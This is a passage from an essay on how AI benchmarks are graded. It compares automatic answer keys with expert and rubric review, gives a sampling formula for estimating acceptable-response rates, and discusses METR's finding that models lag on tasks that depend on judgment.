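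A biology benchmark offers more direct evidence that trying to automate grading is useful. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) presents 24 items in which an agent must draw a scientific conclusion from measurements of where genes are active in a tissue. In one item, the agent receives data from lung tumours and must identify which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of a tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. It chooses patterns from a fixed list and states whether each is more or less common in those parts. A program compares the answer with the key.

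The researchers took candidate conclusions from published studies and tried to reproduce them. They discarded many because the data didn't reliably support them. When they couldn't build an automatic grader for a candidate item, there was usually one of three reasons:

- the conclusion could not be reproduced
- the background information gave the agent too much or too little
- the form of the answer was not yet narrow enough for a program to check

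The first two reasons are real faults that a panel of expert graders might have missed, since the panel could easily have given high marks to a well-argued report whose conclusion matched a published but unreliable finding. The third reason is weaker support for Hendrycks and Woodside because it only restates that the answer was hard to grade.

Narrowing the answer also has a drawback, which Diks and colleagues acknowledge. The same biological data can support several valid conclusions, and an agent that finds one the designers didn't foresee gets no credit. The best systems passed 8 of 72 attempts, or 11.1%. Some of the failed attempts may contain sound findings that the designers had not listed.

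To see what the pass-or-fail grade missed, Diks and colleagues had four model judges score 792 attempts with a rubric about the main decisions in each analysis. Attempts that passed averaged 72.2% on the rubric, and those that failed averaged 45.8%. The judges' scores agreed closely with one another, but the correlation between rubric scores and passing was only 0.24. The researchers use the rubric to study partial progress and keep the automatic grade as the official score.

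### Expert review of a sample

Automatic grading can also reduce the amount of expert review needed. Suppose a system passes the tests on a share *t* of the items, and experts accept a share *c* of the passing responses they read. If experts would reject every response that fails the tests, as METR assumed, the share of items with an acceptable response is *t* × *c*.

Take a benchmark of 1,000 unrelated items on which a system passes 60%. Experts read 100 of the passing responses, chosen at random, and accept 70. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Its standard error is

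√[(0.7 × 1.55)² + (0.6 × 4.58)²] ≈ 3.0 points

where 1.55 and 4.58 are the standard errors of the two percentages. If the experts instead read responses to 100 random items without running any tests, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and they would need to read about 280 to match the first method. The saving comes from not reading responses that the tests have already ruled out. If the tests often reject good work, the estimate will be too low, so the experts should also read a few of the failures.

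This works only where a designer can write tests that catch most bad responses. For a strategy memo or a short story, the experts would have to read every response. Rubrics of yes-or-no criteria are a compromise, but they also miss whatever their writers didn't foresee.

### Using judges who already exist

Reasoning benchmarks have typically used items that are text only, take a person a few hours at most, are easy to grade, and are still done better by human experts than by AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argued in May that this combination no longer works because models now do too well on such items, and recommended giving up at least one of the four properties.

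Three of the four choices keep grading easy: adding images, making the tasks much longer, and setting problems that no person has solved. Epoch AI staff tried adding images. They laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part was first used. Every answer is a single number, yet the best models scored only about 40%. So even if hard items are difficult to find, that is not by itself a reason to abandon answer keys.

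Some important abilities have no answer key. Epoch AI's examples include analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article about the results. Epoch AI welcomed CRUX, a collaboration of researchers who evaluate AI in real settings where nobody can fully specify success in advance or grade it automatically.

For such work, Epoch AI suggests using a profession's existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI systems' proofs by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Mathematicians had refined this way of grading over decades, so nobody had to invent a new standard. AI systems could similarly submit papers to conferences, articles to law reviews or stories to writing contests.

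The Olympiad is an unusually favourable case because its judges award points for each solution, regardless of how other contestants did. A best-paper award goes to one of that year's submissions, so the result depends on the competition, like a win rate. Law reviews and literary magazines reject good work that doesn't suit them or that they have no room for. A single acceptance would be impressive, but a record of acceptances and rejections would be hard to turn into a score comparable from year to year. Even the Olympiad has only six problems, which is too few to separate systems of similar ability.

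In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in an occupation compare a model's finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with one made by a human professional. They can judge qualities that no automatic checker covers, and the result is easy to interpret because the comparison is with a competent person's work. But experts have to review the work of every new model, and the result depends on how good the human example is.

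Employers can also judge models by their own standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the formula at the start of this section would predict this contrast if models do worse on work that is hard to grade.

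### Progress on both kinds of task

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring, which is the reasoning behind Wei's "verifier's law". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures of AI ability after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

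METR has since tested both kinds of task. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented updated results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. For the update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

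The results were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The second result also matters for grading, because a model that can't reliably tell a good argument from a bad one is a questionable grader of open-ended answers. Two tasks can't show how far models lag on judgment in general, and a design that METR's own specialists would use is a demanding standard. The speed at which models are improving at such work matters too. If they are improving as fast as on checkable tasks, the gap mainly means that they will reach a given level later. If they are improving more slowly, a benchmark made only of checkable tasks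 will overstate what models can do by more each year.
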